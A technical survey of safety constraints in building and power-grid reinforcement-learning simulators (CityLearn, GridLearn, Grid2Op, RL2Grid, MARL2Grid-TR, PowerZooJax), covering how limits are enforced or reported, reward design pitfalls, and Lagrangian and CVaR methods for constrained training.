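Version 3 of CityLearn adds a limit on how much power a building can draw. Fonseca and colleagues describe it in a September 2026 paper, using the example of a house with an electric car. The house has a three-phase connection, so its electricity arrives on three live wires, called L1, L2 and L3. Each wire has its own limit, and so does the whole house.

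| | Limit (kW) | Already in use (kW) | Room left (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| L2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| L3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Whole house | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The car charger is connected to L1 and is set to draw 7.2 kW. The house can draw another 5 kW, but L1 can carry only another 3 kW. The simulator therefore supplies 3 kW and records the other 4.2 kW as not supplied.

The wiring determines which limit is tighter. If the charger spread its load evenly over all three phases, 7.2 kW would add 2.4 kW to each, and no phase would exceed its limit. The whole-house limit would then be the tighter one, and the charger could draw only 5 kW.

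In general, the simulator multiplies each request u by a factor α between 0 and 1, so that the building's total power P satisfies

−X ≤ P ≤ I, with P = P⁰ + Σ α u

P⁰ is the power of everything the agent doesn't control, I is the import limit, and X is the export limit. The same condition applies to each phase. In the example, α is 3/7.2, or about 0.42.

The limit is hard for the agent's equipment but not for the building, because the simulator can reduce the agent's requests but not the rest of the household's consumption. If an oven and a kettle draw 8 kW on L1, the charger gets nothing and the simulator records an excess of 1 kW, but no fuse blows and the appliances keep running. Since α can only shrink a request, the simulator also won't discharge a battery to relieve the phase unless the agent has requested it.

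The user also has to switch these limits on. CityLearn treats a limit that a scenario leaves out as infinite, and a building without electrical settings generally behaves as it did in earlier versions. An agent that ran in version 3 may therefore not have faced a power limit.

### What the agent asked for and what it got

If the car in the example needs 20 kWh before it leaves, charging takes under three hours at 7.2 kW but nearly seven hours at 3 kW. The car may not be ready in the morning even if the simulator enforces the power limit perfectly, so version 3 records the requested action, the applied action and the resulting service separately.

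Fonseca and colleagues ran six rule-based controllers for a simulated year in a community of 17 members. A controller from an earlier version requested 49.5 MWh more in total than the power limits allowed. The simulator cut those requests, so a log of applied power alone would not show them. Such a controller depends on the simulator to stay within the limits, and it could overload the connection in a building without the same protection. The requested excess is also a natural candidate for a safety cost, because it is above zero whenever the agent requests too much power, even if no harm follows.

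Taking the service records into account changes the ranking of the controllers. The table gives the results for four controllers. "Ordinary operation" charges each car on arrival and uses the battery in a simple way to store solar power.

| Controller | Yearly cost (thousand euros) | Highest peak (kW) | Cars leaving with the minimum charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from an earlier version | 42.2 | about 111 | 80% |
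| Ordinary operation | 28.7 | 104.7 | 100% |
| Basic price rules | 24.4 | 121.4 | 100% |
| Community-aware rules | 22.0 | 104.6 | 93.8% |

The community-aware rules look best on cost and peak demand, but they met the minimum charge at only 93.8% of the year's 2,757 counted departures, so cars left undercharged about 170 times. The basic price rules always met the minimum charge, but they cost 2,400 euros more and their peak was 16% higher than in ordinary operation. The community would have to decide whether the saving is worth the undercharged departures.

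The choice of indicator also affects how controllers rank here. Ordinary operation gave every car its minimum charge, but it kept charging towards 100%, so only 6.3% of cars left within five percentage points of the charge their owners had requested. An indicator that counts a miss in either direction as a failure would rank ordinary operation far below the community-aware rules, although the drivers would have had more charge than they needed.

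All six controllers follow fixed rules, and the paper reports no learning agent. It therefore demonstrates what version 3 can measure but doesn't show how well a safe learning method would perform in it.

### Deadlines and requests from the grid

For a washing machine or an industrial process with a deadline, the agent chooses the starting step s, which must fall between an earliest and a latest permitted start and also satisfy

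s + d − 1 ≤ deadline

Here d is the number of steps the job takes. With 15-minute steps, a two-hour wash takes eight steps. If it must be done by the end of step 40, the last possible start is step 33. The simulator rejects a start at step 34. If the agent hasn't started the machine by step 33, the simulator records a missed job and doesn't start the machine itself.

A grid operator can ask the community to use more or less power for a while. The simulator then compares the community's power during the request with its average over the previous hour, pays for the response up to the amount requested, and charges a penalty for any shortfall beyond a small tolerance.

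Fonseca and colleagues tested three such requests, covering ten hours and 190 kWh. A controller designed to respond to them delivered 301 kWh, but only 70% of the requested energy earned credit. It still fell short by 52 kWh because it delivered too little in some hours, and a surplus in one hour doesn't make up for a gap in another. The controller would easily have met a budget on the ten-hour total, but checking a limit at each step revealed the shortfall.

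### Faults on purpose

Version 3 can also introduce faults on a schedule. A meter can stop reporting or get stuck on an old value, a forecast can be wrong, a command can fail to arrive, and a battery can become unavailable. Meter and forecast faults change only what the agent observes, while command and battery faults change what the equipment does.

Fonseca and colleagues ran the same controller through the same week with and without faults. The faulty week had four hours of missing meter readings, eight hours of price forecasts that were 0.05 euros per kWh too high, four hours of lost battery commands and four hours with no batteries. While commands were being lost, the community drew about 25 kWh more per hour than in the run without faults. The effect over the whole week was small. As percentages of the reference controller's results, grid imports rose by about 1.1 points and costs by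 0.4, and the highest peak didn't change.

That is mild, but the faults were mild too. They took up 20 of the 168 hours and affected a simple storage controller. A learning agent could react very differently. In this test the simulator replaced missing readings with −9999, and a neural network that treats this as a real measurement is receiving an input unlike anything in its training. Version 3 lets developers check for this before they connect the agent to a real meter.

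### Peaks that disappear in the average

A power limit is less strict when the simulator checks it over longer time steps. A 7.2 kW charger that runs for 15 minutes uses 1.8 kWh. A simulation with hourly steps records this as 1.8 kW for the whole hour, a quarter of the charger's actual power.

Fonseca and colleagues measured the effect using a year of artificial data for an energy community, with values every 15 seconds. They averaged the data over longer steps, which leaves the year's energy use unchanged at 349 MWh.

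| Time step | Highest peak in the year (kW) | Highest peak on one selected day (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 281.5 | 231.0 |
| 15 minutes | 188.2 | 104.8 |
| 1 hour | 96.8 | 63.9 |

With a limit of 150 kW, the hourly data would show no violations all year, while the 15-second data would show a peak almost twice the limit. An average can never exceed the highest value it includes, so an hourly simulation can miss violations of a power limit but can't produce false ones.

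Some cables and transformers can carry a brief overload without damage because they take time to heat up, so the right time step depends on the equipment that the limit protects. The data were also artificial, with deliberately short bursts of high power, and a community with steadier demand would show a smaller gap. Still, the paper's year-long comparison of six controllers used hourly steps. The community-aware rules appear never to have requested too much power in that comparison, but this result holds only for hourly averages.

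### The missing grid

Version 3 sets no limits beyond each building's connection to the grid. If 17 buildings each draw 10 kW, each is within a 12 kW limit, but the 170 kW total could overload a transformer rated for 150 kW. Version 3 would report the total without marking it as a violation. It doesn't model shared cables, transformers or voltages. It also counts only active power, the part that does useful work, and leaves out reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid and strongly affects voltage.

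*GridLearn* (Pigott, Crozier and colleagues, 2021), an extension of CityLearn's first version, fills part of this gap by connecting the buildings to the power flow program pandapower. Voltage matters because equipment can fail if it strays too far from its intended value. Solar panels raise it when they send power into the grid, and heavy demand lowers it. Engineers give voltage as a multiple of the intended value, so 1.04 means 4% above it.

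The test network had 33 connection points and 192 buildings, all with solar panels. Half of the buildings had a learning agent, trained with PPO, and the rest followed fixed rules. Each agent could store heat or cold, reduce its solar output or adjust the reactive power from its inverter, the device that connects solar panels to the grid. It saw the voltage v at its own connection and received the reward

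r = 1 − (α(v − 1))²

where α here is a scaling factor for the building. The agents acted at the same moment and could not coordinate.

Pigott and colleagues counted how often voltages passed four thresholds, compared with a network in which every building followed the rules.

| Voltage | All buildings on rules | Half with learning agents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.04 | 812 | 532 | 34.4% |
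| Above 1.03 | 6,361 | 6,156 | 3.2% |
| Below 0.97 | 2,867 | 2,804 | 2.2% |
| Below 0.96 | 1,035 | 1,018 | 1.6% |

The abstract gives the 34% reduction, the best of the four results. The agents helped with the highest voltages but did little about low ones, and deviations from the intended voltage fell by only 0.5% on average. At times the network's highest voltage was higher than under the rules. The agents also let their batteries run flat at the start of the test and never recharged them, because the reward gave them no reason to.

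As a test of safety, GridLearn has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to version 2. It calculates grid voltages, but the buildings still meet their heating and cooling needs before anything else, so comfort is guaranteed again. Voltage is only a term in the reward. GridLearn doesn't block actions that would push the voltage too high or return a separate safety cost, although a researcher could calculate one from the voltages. The study also sets no limit on the current in each line. Testing whether an agent can keep power lines from overloading requires a simulator built around the network instead of the buildings.

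The table lists the limits in all three versions and in GridLearn. "Enforced" means that the simulator changes the agent's action or withholds power, and "reported" means that it measures the result without preventing it.

| Limit | Where it exists | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, cooling and hot water must meet demand | Version 1; later versions for needs the agent doesn't control directly | Enforced, except during power cuts |
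| Capacity and charging power of tanks and batteries | All versions | Enforced |
| Indoor temperature within the comfort band | Versions 2 and 3 | Reported; otherwise left to the reward |
| Few thermostat overrides | Version 2 | Reported; otherwise left to the reward |
| No grid power during a power cut | Version 2 | Enforced; unmet energy needs and discomfort reported |
| Total power of a building and of each phase | Version 3, if the user sets it | Enforced on the agent's equipment; any remaining excess reported |
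| Charge of electric cars at departure | Version 3; a target the agent can observe in version 2 | Reported; otherwise left to the reward |
| Start times and deadlines of appliances | Version 3 | Start times enforced; missed jobs reported |
| Requests from the grid operator | Version 3 | Reported, with payments and penalties |
| Peak demand of the whole district | All versions | Reported, with no maximum |
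| Voltage | GridLearn only | Calculated and left to the reward |
| Line limits, transformer limits and grid frequency | None | Absent |

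## Which limits do power-grid simulators place on a controller?

Transmission grids carry electricity at high voltage from power stations to cities and regions, and distribution grids deliver it to homes and businesses at lower voltages. CityLearn models neither kind of grid, but several other simulators do.

Wires store almost no energy, so generators must always produce as much as customers use, plus what the lines lose as heat. If they produce too little, they slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls. Each generator also has a ramp limit, which is the most its output can rise or fall in a given time.

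Every line also has a limit, because current heats the line and too much heat can damage it. The usual measure of a line's loading is ρ, the ratio of the current flow to the line's limit, as the Grid2Op tutorial *Observation* explains. A line with ρ = 0.9 carries 90% of what it safely can. Voltages must also stay within a band around their intended value.

### How one lost line can cause a blackout

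Suppose a city draws 270 MW from a power station over three lines. The lines are electrically identical, so each carries 90 MW, but they have different limits. Then a storm cuts line A.

| Line | Limit (MW) | Before the storm | After A is lost | After B is lost too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 MW (90%) | – | – |
| B | 120 | 90 MW (75%) | 135 MW (113%) | – |
| C | 160 | 90 MW (56%) | 135 MW (84%) | 270 MW (169%) |

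Lines B and C have a combined limit of 280 MW, which exceeds the city's demand of 270 MW. But power divides according to the lines' electrical properties, not their limits, so B is overloaded while C stays below its limit. If the overload lasts too long, protection equipment disconnects B to prevent damage. Line C then has to carry all 270 MW, so it overloads and disconnects too. This chain of failures, which engineers call a cascade, leaves the city without power.

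A small power station inside the city could prevent it by supplying 30 MW, which would leave B and C with 120 MW each. That works if the station can add 30 MW within five minutes. If it can add only 5 MW every five minutes, B is still carrying 127.5 MW after 15 minutes. An operator could also disconnect customers who use 30 MW so that the rest keep power.

### What an agent can do in Grid2Op

RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, built the open-source simulator Grid2Op to test grid controllers. It is the basis of the competition series Learning to Run a Power Network. Data files give each generator's planned output and each customer's demand, and a power flow program calculates the resulting flow on every line.

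According to the Grid2Op documentation, an agent can connect or disconnect a line and charge or discharge storage units. It can also redispatch generators, raising the output of some and lowering that of others within their ramp limits, and curtail a wind or solar farm so that it produces less than the weather allows.

The controller can also rearrange the connections inside a substation. Each substation normally has two busbars, which are metal bars that join the lines, generators and customers attached to them. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes how power flows through the grid. This costs almost nothing, whereas redispatching and curtailment mean paying for changes to planned production. But choosing an arrangement is difficult because there are so many, with 64 ways to split seven devices between two busbars and 65,536 ways to split 17.

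Grid2Op's *Parameters* lists the default rules. An agent may change the status of one line and rearrange one substation per step. The simulator disconnects a line after two steps above its limit, or immediately if the flow passes a higher threshold, for example twice the limit. The line then stays out of service for ten steps. With five-minute steps, an agent in the three-line example would have about ten minutes to relieve line B.

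A Grid2Op episode ends (a "game over" in the documentation) when the simulator can't compute a workable state for the grid, which happens if demand goes unmet or part of the grid is cut off from the rest. By default, an impossible request also ends the episode. For example, the agent's curtailment and storage actions might leave a gap of 110 MW when the controllable generators can raise their output by only 100 MW in one step. Users can set Grid2Op to trim such requests to what is feasible, but the documentation calls this "a bit 'cheating'" because the simulator uses exact data about the next step to do it.

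In Grid2Op, an agent also used to lose the game if it deliberately cut off a customer, so it could not have sacrificed 30 MW to save the city. Since version 1.11.0, users can let the episode continue after an agent disconnects a customer or a generator, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* (2026). This option is off by default.

### RL2Grid: surviving for a month

Competitors in Learning to Run a Power Network chose their own observations and actions, which made their agents hard to compare. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) fixes these choices in 39 standard tasks. Its co-authors include staff of RTE and of the British and German operators National Grid ESO and 50Hertz. The agent has to keep a grid of 14, 36 or 118 substations running for a month in five-minute steps. Some tasks include scheduled maintenance, and some an "opponent" that disconnects lines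 without warning, as a storm might.

In 32 tasks the agent can only switch connections, and in the other seven it redispatches generators and curtails renewable output. The switching tasks have up to five difficulty levels, ranging from 50 available actions to more than 70,000. To choose the actions for the easier levels, Marchesini and colleagues simulated every action and ranked them by how long the grid survived.

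Limits enter these tasks in three ways. Unmet demand or a disconnected part of the grid ends the episode. The reward also reflects the state of the lines:

R = α R_survive + β R_overload + η R_cost

R_survive is a bonus for each step the grid keeps running. R_overload rises with the spare capacity on the lines and falls with overloads and disconnections. R_cost is a penalty for redispatching and energy losses. The weights α, β and η set the relative importance of the three terms.

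Each switching task also has two constrained versions, which makes 64 more tasks. One version returns a safety cost for unmet demand or a disconnected area, and its limit on that cost is zero. The other adds 1 to the cost for every overloaded line at every step, and 1 for every line that the simulator has disconnected to protect it. The total over the episode must stay within a set limit.

The main measure is survival, the share of the episode completed before the grid collapses. The table shows results for the easiest switching level, where the agent can choose from only the 50 best-ranked actions. Under the "idle rule", the agent acts only when at least one line is above 95% of its limit.

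| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with the idle rule | Best result of any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 99% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

On the smallest grid, a simple rule from control-room practice turned a fairly good agent into a nearly perfect one. On the larger grids, even the best method kept the grid running for only about a week on average, despite having an easier choice of actions. In the redispatching tasks, where Marchesini and colleagues tested the algorithms without such rules, no agent kept the grid running for more than 25% of the month.

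These numbers partly reflect computing time. Every run had a limit of 48 hours, so slower methods trained for fewer steps.

Marchesini and colleagues trained agents on the 14-substation grid using PPO with a Lagrangian method. These constrained agents did worse than agents trained without constraints. They failed to control the grid, did not reliably stay within their constraint limits, and had more severe overloads.

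### MARL2Grid-TR: dividing the grid among agents

Several control centres usually share a real grid, and each sees its own area best. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the same kind of grid among several agents. Three agents share the 14-substation grid. The 118-substation grid has 11 agents in the switching task, and the redispatching task adds one more that adjusts conventional generators across the whole grid.

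The agents share the safety costs, so if one agent relieves a line in its own area by overloading a line in another, every agent receives the cost. This makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions led to a cost, but it matches the physics, because a change in one place alters flows throughout the grid.

The table shows average survival on two years of test data. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO that uses information from the whole grid during training but lets each agent act separately afterwards. MASAC adapts SAC in the same way, and QPLEX learns to score the agents' combined actions.

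| Controller | 14 substations, switching | 118 substations, redispatching |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Reconnects lines when possible | – | 34% |
| One PPO agent for the whole grid | 38% | 67% |
| MAPPO | 79% | 58% |
| QPLEX | 4% | – |
| MASAC | – | 25% |
| MAPPO, budget for unmet demand and cut-off areas | 19% | – |
| MAPPO, budget for overloads | 4% | – |

On the small grid, several agents did better than one at switching. On the large grid, a single agent did better at redispatching, but only after about 10 million training steps. At 3 million, it was behind MAPPO, a multi-agent method. In the large grid's switching task, MAPPO's survival was close to zero.

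Marchesini and colleagues give several reasons for this failure. Useful sequences of switches are rare among tens of thousands of possible actions, a switch that helps one area can overload a distant line, and an early mistake can leave the grid in a state that no action can fix. The idle rule, which greatly helped single agents in RL2Grid, lowered survival on the small grid to about 20% here because the agents acted on fewer steps and so had less chance to learn to coordinate.

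The results in RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR aren't directly comparable. On the 14-substation grid, the single PPO agent survived for 74% of the time in RL2Grid, where it chose from 50 preselected actions, and 38% in MARL2Grid-TR. For the redispatching tasks, MARL2Grid-TR uses a simpler reward and adds a rule that reconnects lines and otherwise takes no action until a problem arises. These changes may explain much of the improvement over RL2Grid.

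### PowerZooJax: a separate cost for each kind of failure

The five tasks in Pan and colleagues' PowerZooJax cover more of the power system than RL2Grid does, from an electricity market to a data centre. Each task simulates one day, in five-minute steps for the data centre and half-hour steps for the others.

| Task | What the agents decide | Separate safety costs |
|---|---|---|
| Generation companies | Five companies' price offers in an electricity market | Line overload, in MW |
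| Transmission operator | Which of 54 generators run, and how much each produces | Line overload, in MW; reserve shortfall, in MW |
| Distribution operator | When six large customers reduce or postpone their use | Number of points with voltage outside the band |
| Small devices | Settings of four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads | Number of points outside the voltage band; number of overloaded lines; device feasibility |
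| Data-centre microgrid | Computing jobs, cooling, battery and diesel generator | Power shortfall; degrees of overheating; unfinished jobs |

Reserve is spare capacity on generators that are already running, which can replace a failed generator or cover an unexpected rise in demand. The transmission task requires a reserve of 5% of demand. If demand is 4,000 MW and the running generators can produce 4,150 MW, the reserve is 150 MW, which is 50 MW less than the required 200 MW. Customers don't notice the shortfall, but it leaves the grid less able to cope with the next fault.

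In the transmission task, the simulator itself enforces the ramp limits and keeps each generator on or off for a minimum time after a switch. It then runs an optimisation that chooses each generator's output, taking account of the line limits and the agent's preferences. So the agent has more influence over which generators are available than over the exact flow on each line. None of the controllers that Pan and colleagues tested, including one trained with the safety costs, kept every line within its limit at every step.

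The device feasibility cost counts requests that a battery can't carry out because it is full or empty, but it can also penalize a solar inverter for leaving available solar power unused, which loses money but isn't dangerous. The market task reports line overload only as a diagnostic, and no company has to keep it within a budget. The learning companies in that task made a combined profit of about £395,000 a day, compared with £6,934 if they had all offered their power at cost, and no safety cost includes the higher prices.

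A separate cost is also uninformative if no controller incurs it. In the ordinary version of the small-devices task, leaving every device idle caused no voltage violations, and the voltage never rose above its intended value, so the upper limit went untested. Harder versions did separate the controllers. When Pan and colleagues narrowed the permitted band from 6% to 4% either side of the intended value, idle devices gave violations in 8.7 of the day's 48 steps, and the best learned controllers in 4.9. When they increased demand instead, the figures were 0.93 and 0.23. In the ordinary data-centre test, no controller overheated the servers or ran short of power, including one that did no scheduling. Success in either ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to respect those limits.

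### Why speed matters

Training and testing agents on grids takes a lot of computation. The experiments in MARL2Grid-TR needed about 120,000 hours of processor time. One reason is that most grid simulators run on ordinary processors while the agent's neural network trains on a graphics processor, so the two must exchange data at every step. Pan and colleagues rewrote the power calculations in JAX, a programming library, so that the simulation and the training can run together on the graphics processor, with thousands of copies of the grid in parallel.

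They compared this with two conventional set-ups. The table gives the time needed for the same amount of training, using the slower conventional one.

| Task | Training steps | PowerZooJax | Conventional set-up | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation companies | 5 million | 67 seconds | 3.0 hours | 161 times |
| Transmission operator | 20 million | 8.6 minutes | 3.0 hours | 21 times |
| Distribution operator | 3 million | 32 seconds | 1.1 hours | 117 times |
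| Small devices | 10 million | 79 seconds | 17.2 hours | 780 times |
| Data-centre microgrid | 1 million | 33 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 8 times |

The data-centre task gains least because it involves no power flow calculation across a network. For the transmission task, the two conventional set-ups took 10,799 and 10,801 seconds, almost exactly three hours. A time limit may have cut them off, in which case the real speed-up is larger.

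Fast simulation helps safety research mainly by letting researchers observe rare failures. Suppose a trained agent causes a serious overload on one day in 10,000. To see about ten such days, a researcher has to simulate 100,000 days, or 4.8 million half-hour steps. With 4,096 copies of the grid in parallel, PowerZooJax simulates 53,724 steps of the transmission task per second and needs about a minute and a half. The conventional set-up simulates 411 steps per second and needs more than three hours. The gap grows when a researcher repeats the test for several agents, random seeds and kinds of bad weather.

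Simpler physics can also make a simulator faster. The transmission task uses a "direct current" approximation, a set of linear equations that gives the flow of active power but not the voltages. Grid2Op normally solves the full equations for alternating current, and its documentation describes its direct-current mode as much faster but less precise. The distribution tasks in PowerZooJax calculate voltages, so their speed-ups don't depend on this approximation.

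### Ending the episode, lowering the reward or reporting a cost

A reward that looks sensible can be highest during a blackout. A tutorial notebook, Grid2Op (2020), describes a reward for spare capacity on the lines, where a disconnected line counts as completely unused. Before the storm in the three-line example, the lines' spare shares of capacity are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.44, or 0.79 in total. If the agent disconnects all three lines, the total rises to 3, the highest possible, and the city has no power. Grid2Op prevents this by ending the episode, so the agent loses every later reward.

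Ending the episode teaches an agent to avoid collapse only if the expected later rewards are positive. If the reward is the negative of the operating cost, as in the transmission task of PowerZooJax, each further step lowers the total, and an agent could gain by causing a blackout early. That task avoids the problem by running for a fixed 48 steps.

Termination also doesn't measure the size of a failure, so an agent that leaves one village without power gets the same result as one that blacks out a country. The agent never practises restoring the supply, because the simulation stops when a real operator's hardest work begins. Termination also doesn't record a line that was overloaded for one step and then recovered.

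Subtracting overloads from the reward gives the agent a warning before the grid collapses, but it also lets the agent offset an overload on one line with lighter loads on others. The redispatching reward in MARL2Grid-TR is 1 minus the average loading of the connected lines. If ten lines are each at 50% of their limits, the reward is 0.5. If nine are at 30% and one is at 120%, the average is 39% and the reward is 0.61. The second reward is higher, although one line is about to trip. Marchesini and colleagues chose this reward because agents learned better with it, and the eventual loss of the grid still discourages overloads. But a high average reward does not show that every line was within its limit.

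A separate safety cost keeps the overload visible, but its usefulness depends on what it counts. After the storm in the example, line B is 15 MW over its limit. After B trips, line C is 110 MW over. The transmission cost in PowerZooJax would rise from 15 to 110. The overload cost in RL2Grid would rise only from 1 to 2, because it counts one overloaded line and one disconnected line regardless of the size of the overload.

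Totalling overloads over the episode can also make a failed agent look safe. The version of MAPPO with an overload budget lost the 14-substation grid after 4% of the episode on average, little more than a day. An agent that loses the grid so early has little time to accumulate overloads, so it can meet a monthly budget by failing. This total should therefore be read together with survival time, or divided by the number of steps survived.

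The other budget in MARL2Grid-TR adds little to what the end of the episode already records. Unmet demand and cut-off areas both end the episode, so an agent meets the budget of zero only if the grid survives to the end. The agent with this budget had an average survival of 19%, so at least 81% of its episodes ended early and broke the limit. These survival rates give little support to the claim by Marchesini and colleagues that the constrained agents' results on safety costs are promising.

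Reporting a cost also teaches an agent nothing unless its learning algorithm uses that cost, which ordinary PPO does not.

### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op calculates a new steady state of the grid every five minutes. Much of what turns a fault into a blackout happens within seconds, as generators slow down, voltages swing and automatic devices react. Marchesini and colleagues note that their benchmark omits these fast changes, along with the detailed behaviour of protection equipment and of the inverters that connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. An agent could therefore choose a switching action that leads to a safe steady state in the simulator but would make a real grid fail before reaching that state.

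The half-hour steps in most PowerZooJax tasks can also hide a short overload by averaging it out, as hourly steps do in CityLearn. If a line runs at 120% of its limit for ten minutes and at 80% for the next twenty, it averages 93% over the half hour, so PowerZooJax records no overload, though the same line could trip in Grid2Op.

The rule for tripping lines is a simplification, and it differs between papers. RL2Grid allows two steps of overload, while MARL2Grid-TR allows three. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, rather than accept ten minutes of overload. Operators also can't connect every device to every busbar, and frequent switching may wear out the equipment. The simulator doesn't distinguish maintenance that requires a crew on site from work that can be done remotely.

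Controllers in simulators often have better information than real operators do. In PowerZooJax's transmission task, for example, the agent receives a perfect forecast of total demand for the next two hours. The simulated grids are also small, whereas real operators manage hundreds or thousands of connection points. Grid2Op's production and demand data are realistic but artificial.

The most important missing rule is probably N−1 security, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single component and which grid operators routinely plan for. RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR only approximate it with an opponent that disconnects lines at random, so an agent may never face the one loss that would bring down its grid. The three-line example fails the N−1 test even before the storm. Every line is then at or below 90% of its limit, so an overload cost would be zero, but losing line A would black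 out the city.

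## Does charging an agent for violations keep it within the limits?

The simplest way to train an agent with a safety cost is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. A designer can fix the weight in advance or let training adjust it. In simulated buildings and grids, both approaches have reduced violations in some tasks and failed in others.

### What a fixed weight does

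Nweye and colleagues used the second version of CityLearn to train an SAC agent to run the heat pump that cooled a house, and tested four values of a weight, m, in its reward. The agent's penalty was the number of degrees between the indoor temperature and the target, multiplied by m when the room was colder than the target. The reward did not count electricity, so over-cooling stood in for wasted power.

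| Weight m | Electricity (kWh) | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Average error when too cold (°C) | Average error when too warm (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384.8 | 201.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 373.0 | 195.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 352.5 | 315.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 338.1 | 399.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 3 slightly reduced both electricity use and total discomfort. Above 3, each kilowatt-hour saved added nearly six degree-hours of discomfort, because the house was too warm.

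The agent can't hit the target temperature exactly, so a high penalty for one kind of error makes it favour the other. If each degree below the target is penalised m times as heavily as a degree above it, and the agent's errors have the same spread wherever it aims, it earns the most reward when the room is below the target 1/(1 + m) of the time. That is half the time with m = 1 and about 8% with m = 12.

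Suppose the owner will accept 250 degree-hours. Based on the table, the right weight is probably between 3 and 6, but the designer can find it only by training more agents. A hotter summer or a better-insulated house would change the right weight.

In other tasks, the penalty's weight may hardly matter. Pan and colleagues doubled the penalty for voltage violations from 4 to 8 in their task with twelve small devices. In a stress test with a narrower voltage band, the agents still broke the limit in an average of 4.91 of the day's 48 steps.

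Setting two weights at once is harder. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, simulated buildings that had to keep their average use of grid power below 27% of peak demand without postponing their own needs forever. They trained 414 agents, each with a different fixed pair of weights for these two limits, and only seven pairs satisfied both. With the first weight at 13, the second worked at −15 and −20 but at no value tested in between. Some of this irregularity may be due to chance, since they trained only one agent per pair.

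### How the Lagrangian method finds the weight

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. It starts from the constrained problem, which is to maximise the expected reward J_R(π) while keeping the expected safety cost J_C(π) within the budget c. It then combines the two in one expression with a weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, that can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − c)

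An opponent who sees the policy could pick λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within the budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the budget.

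Training reverses the order of the two choices:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ]

For a fixed λ, the term λc is a constant, so the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward at each step reduced by λ times the safety cost. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues note that both orders give the same optimum in problems like theirs, a property called strong duality. Strong duality holds for ideal policies, which a neural network can only approximate.

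The outer problem gives the rule for changing the weight. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost and sets

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η (J_C − c) }

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

In effect, λ is the amount of energy that counts as much as one degree-hour of discomfort. In the cooling experiment, a weight above 3 traded about six degree-hours for one kilowatt-hour, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.17 kWh per degree-hour. The designer can now state the limit directly in degree-hours instead of guessing λ.

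### Why the weight can oscillate

The rule sets the weight λ from past costs, and the agent needs time to respond to a new weight. Suppose an agent's monthly cost is 1,000 with no charge and falls by 100 for each unit of λ, but only one round after λ changes. If the budget is 720, the right weight is 2.8. The table shows the rule's results with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.0025.

| Round | Weight (large steps) | Cost (large steps) | Weight (small steps) | Cost (small steps) |
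|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 720 | 1.4 | 930 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 440 | 1.9 | 860 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 440 | 2.3 | 808 |
| 6 | 0 | 720 | 2.5 | 773 |
| 7 | 0 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 751 |

With large steps, the weight overshoots and the same six rounds repeat forever. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 720, but the agent is far over budget in two of the six rounds. Small steps remove the oscillation but leave the agent over budget in every round shown.

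The weight λ can oscillate even when there is no delay. Suppose an agent can choose between two policies, one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1,000, the other with a reward of 4 and a cost of 400. The first scores higher when λ is below 0.01, and the second scores higher when it is above. The best solution within a budget of 720 uses the first policy about half the time, but no single weight makes an agent do that. The update rule pushes λ back and forth across 0.01, so the final policy depends on when training stops.

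*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) also describes these updates as potentially unstable in practice, though its tests involve emergency braking and other control problems rather than energy.

The method also needs violations to learn. The penalty weight starts at zero in the example, as it did when McCarthy and colleagues trained agents in CityLearn, so at first the agent is not penalized for discomfort. The weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget.

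As violations become rare, there is less signal for adjusting the penalty weight, as Hao and colleagues also point out. Pan and colleagues collected 12,288 steps of experience per round in their transmission task. A violation that happens once in 100,000 steps would appear in only about one round in eight, and the measured violation rate would be zero in the rest.

A designer still has to choose the step size. Pan and colleagues used values from 0.00002 to 0.005 in different tasks, a 250-fold range. They also set a budget of zero in two tasks. Because the cost can't be negative, the weight can then never fall under the rule above, so violations early in training can leave the agent permanently overcautious.

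### Charging for the worst months

The methods so far charge for the average cost. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes the agent pay for bad outcomes instead. If X is the total cost of an episode,

CVaR_α(X) = E[ X | X ≥ q ]

where q is the level that X exceeds with probability α. With α = 0.05 and monthly episodes, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 5% of months.

Suppose 95 months out of 100 have a cost of 600 and five have a cost of 1,000. The average is 620, so with a budget of 720 an ordinary Lagrangian method lowers the penalty weight. CVaR is 1,000, so a method that uses CVaR in place of J_C raises the weight. CVaR is never below the average, so a policy that keeps CVaR within the budget also keeps the average within it.

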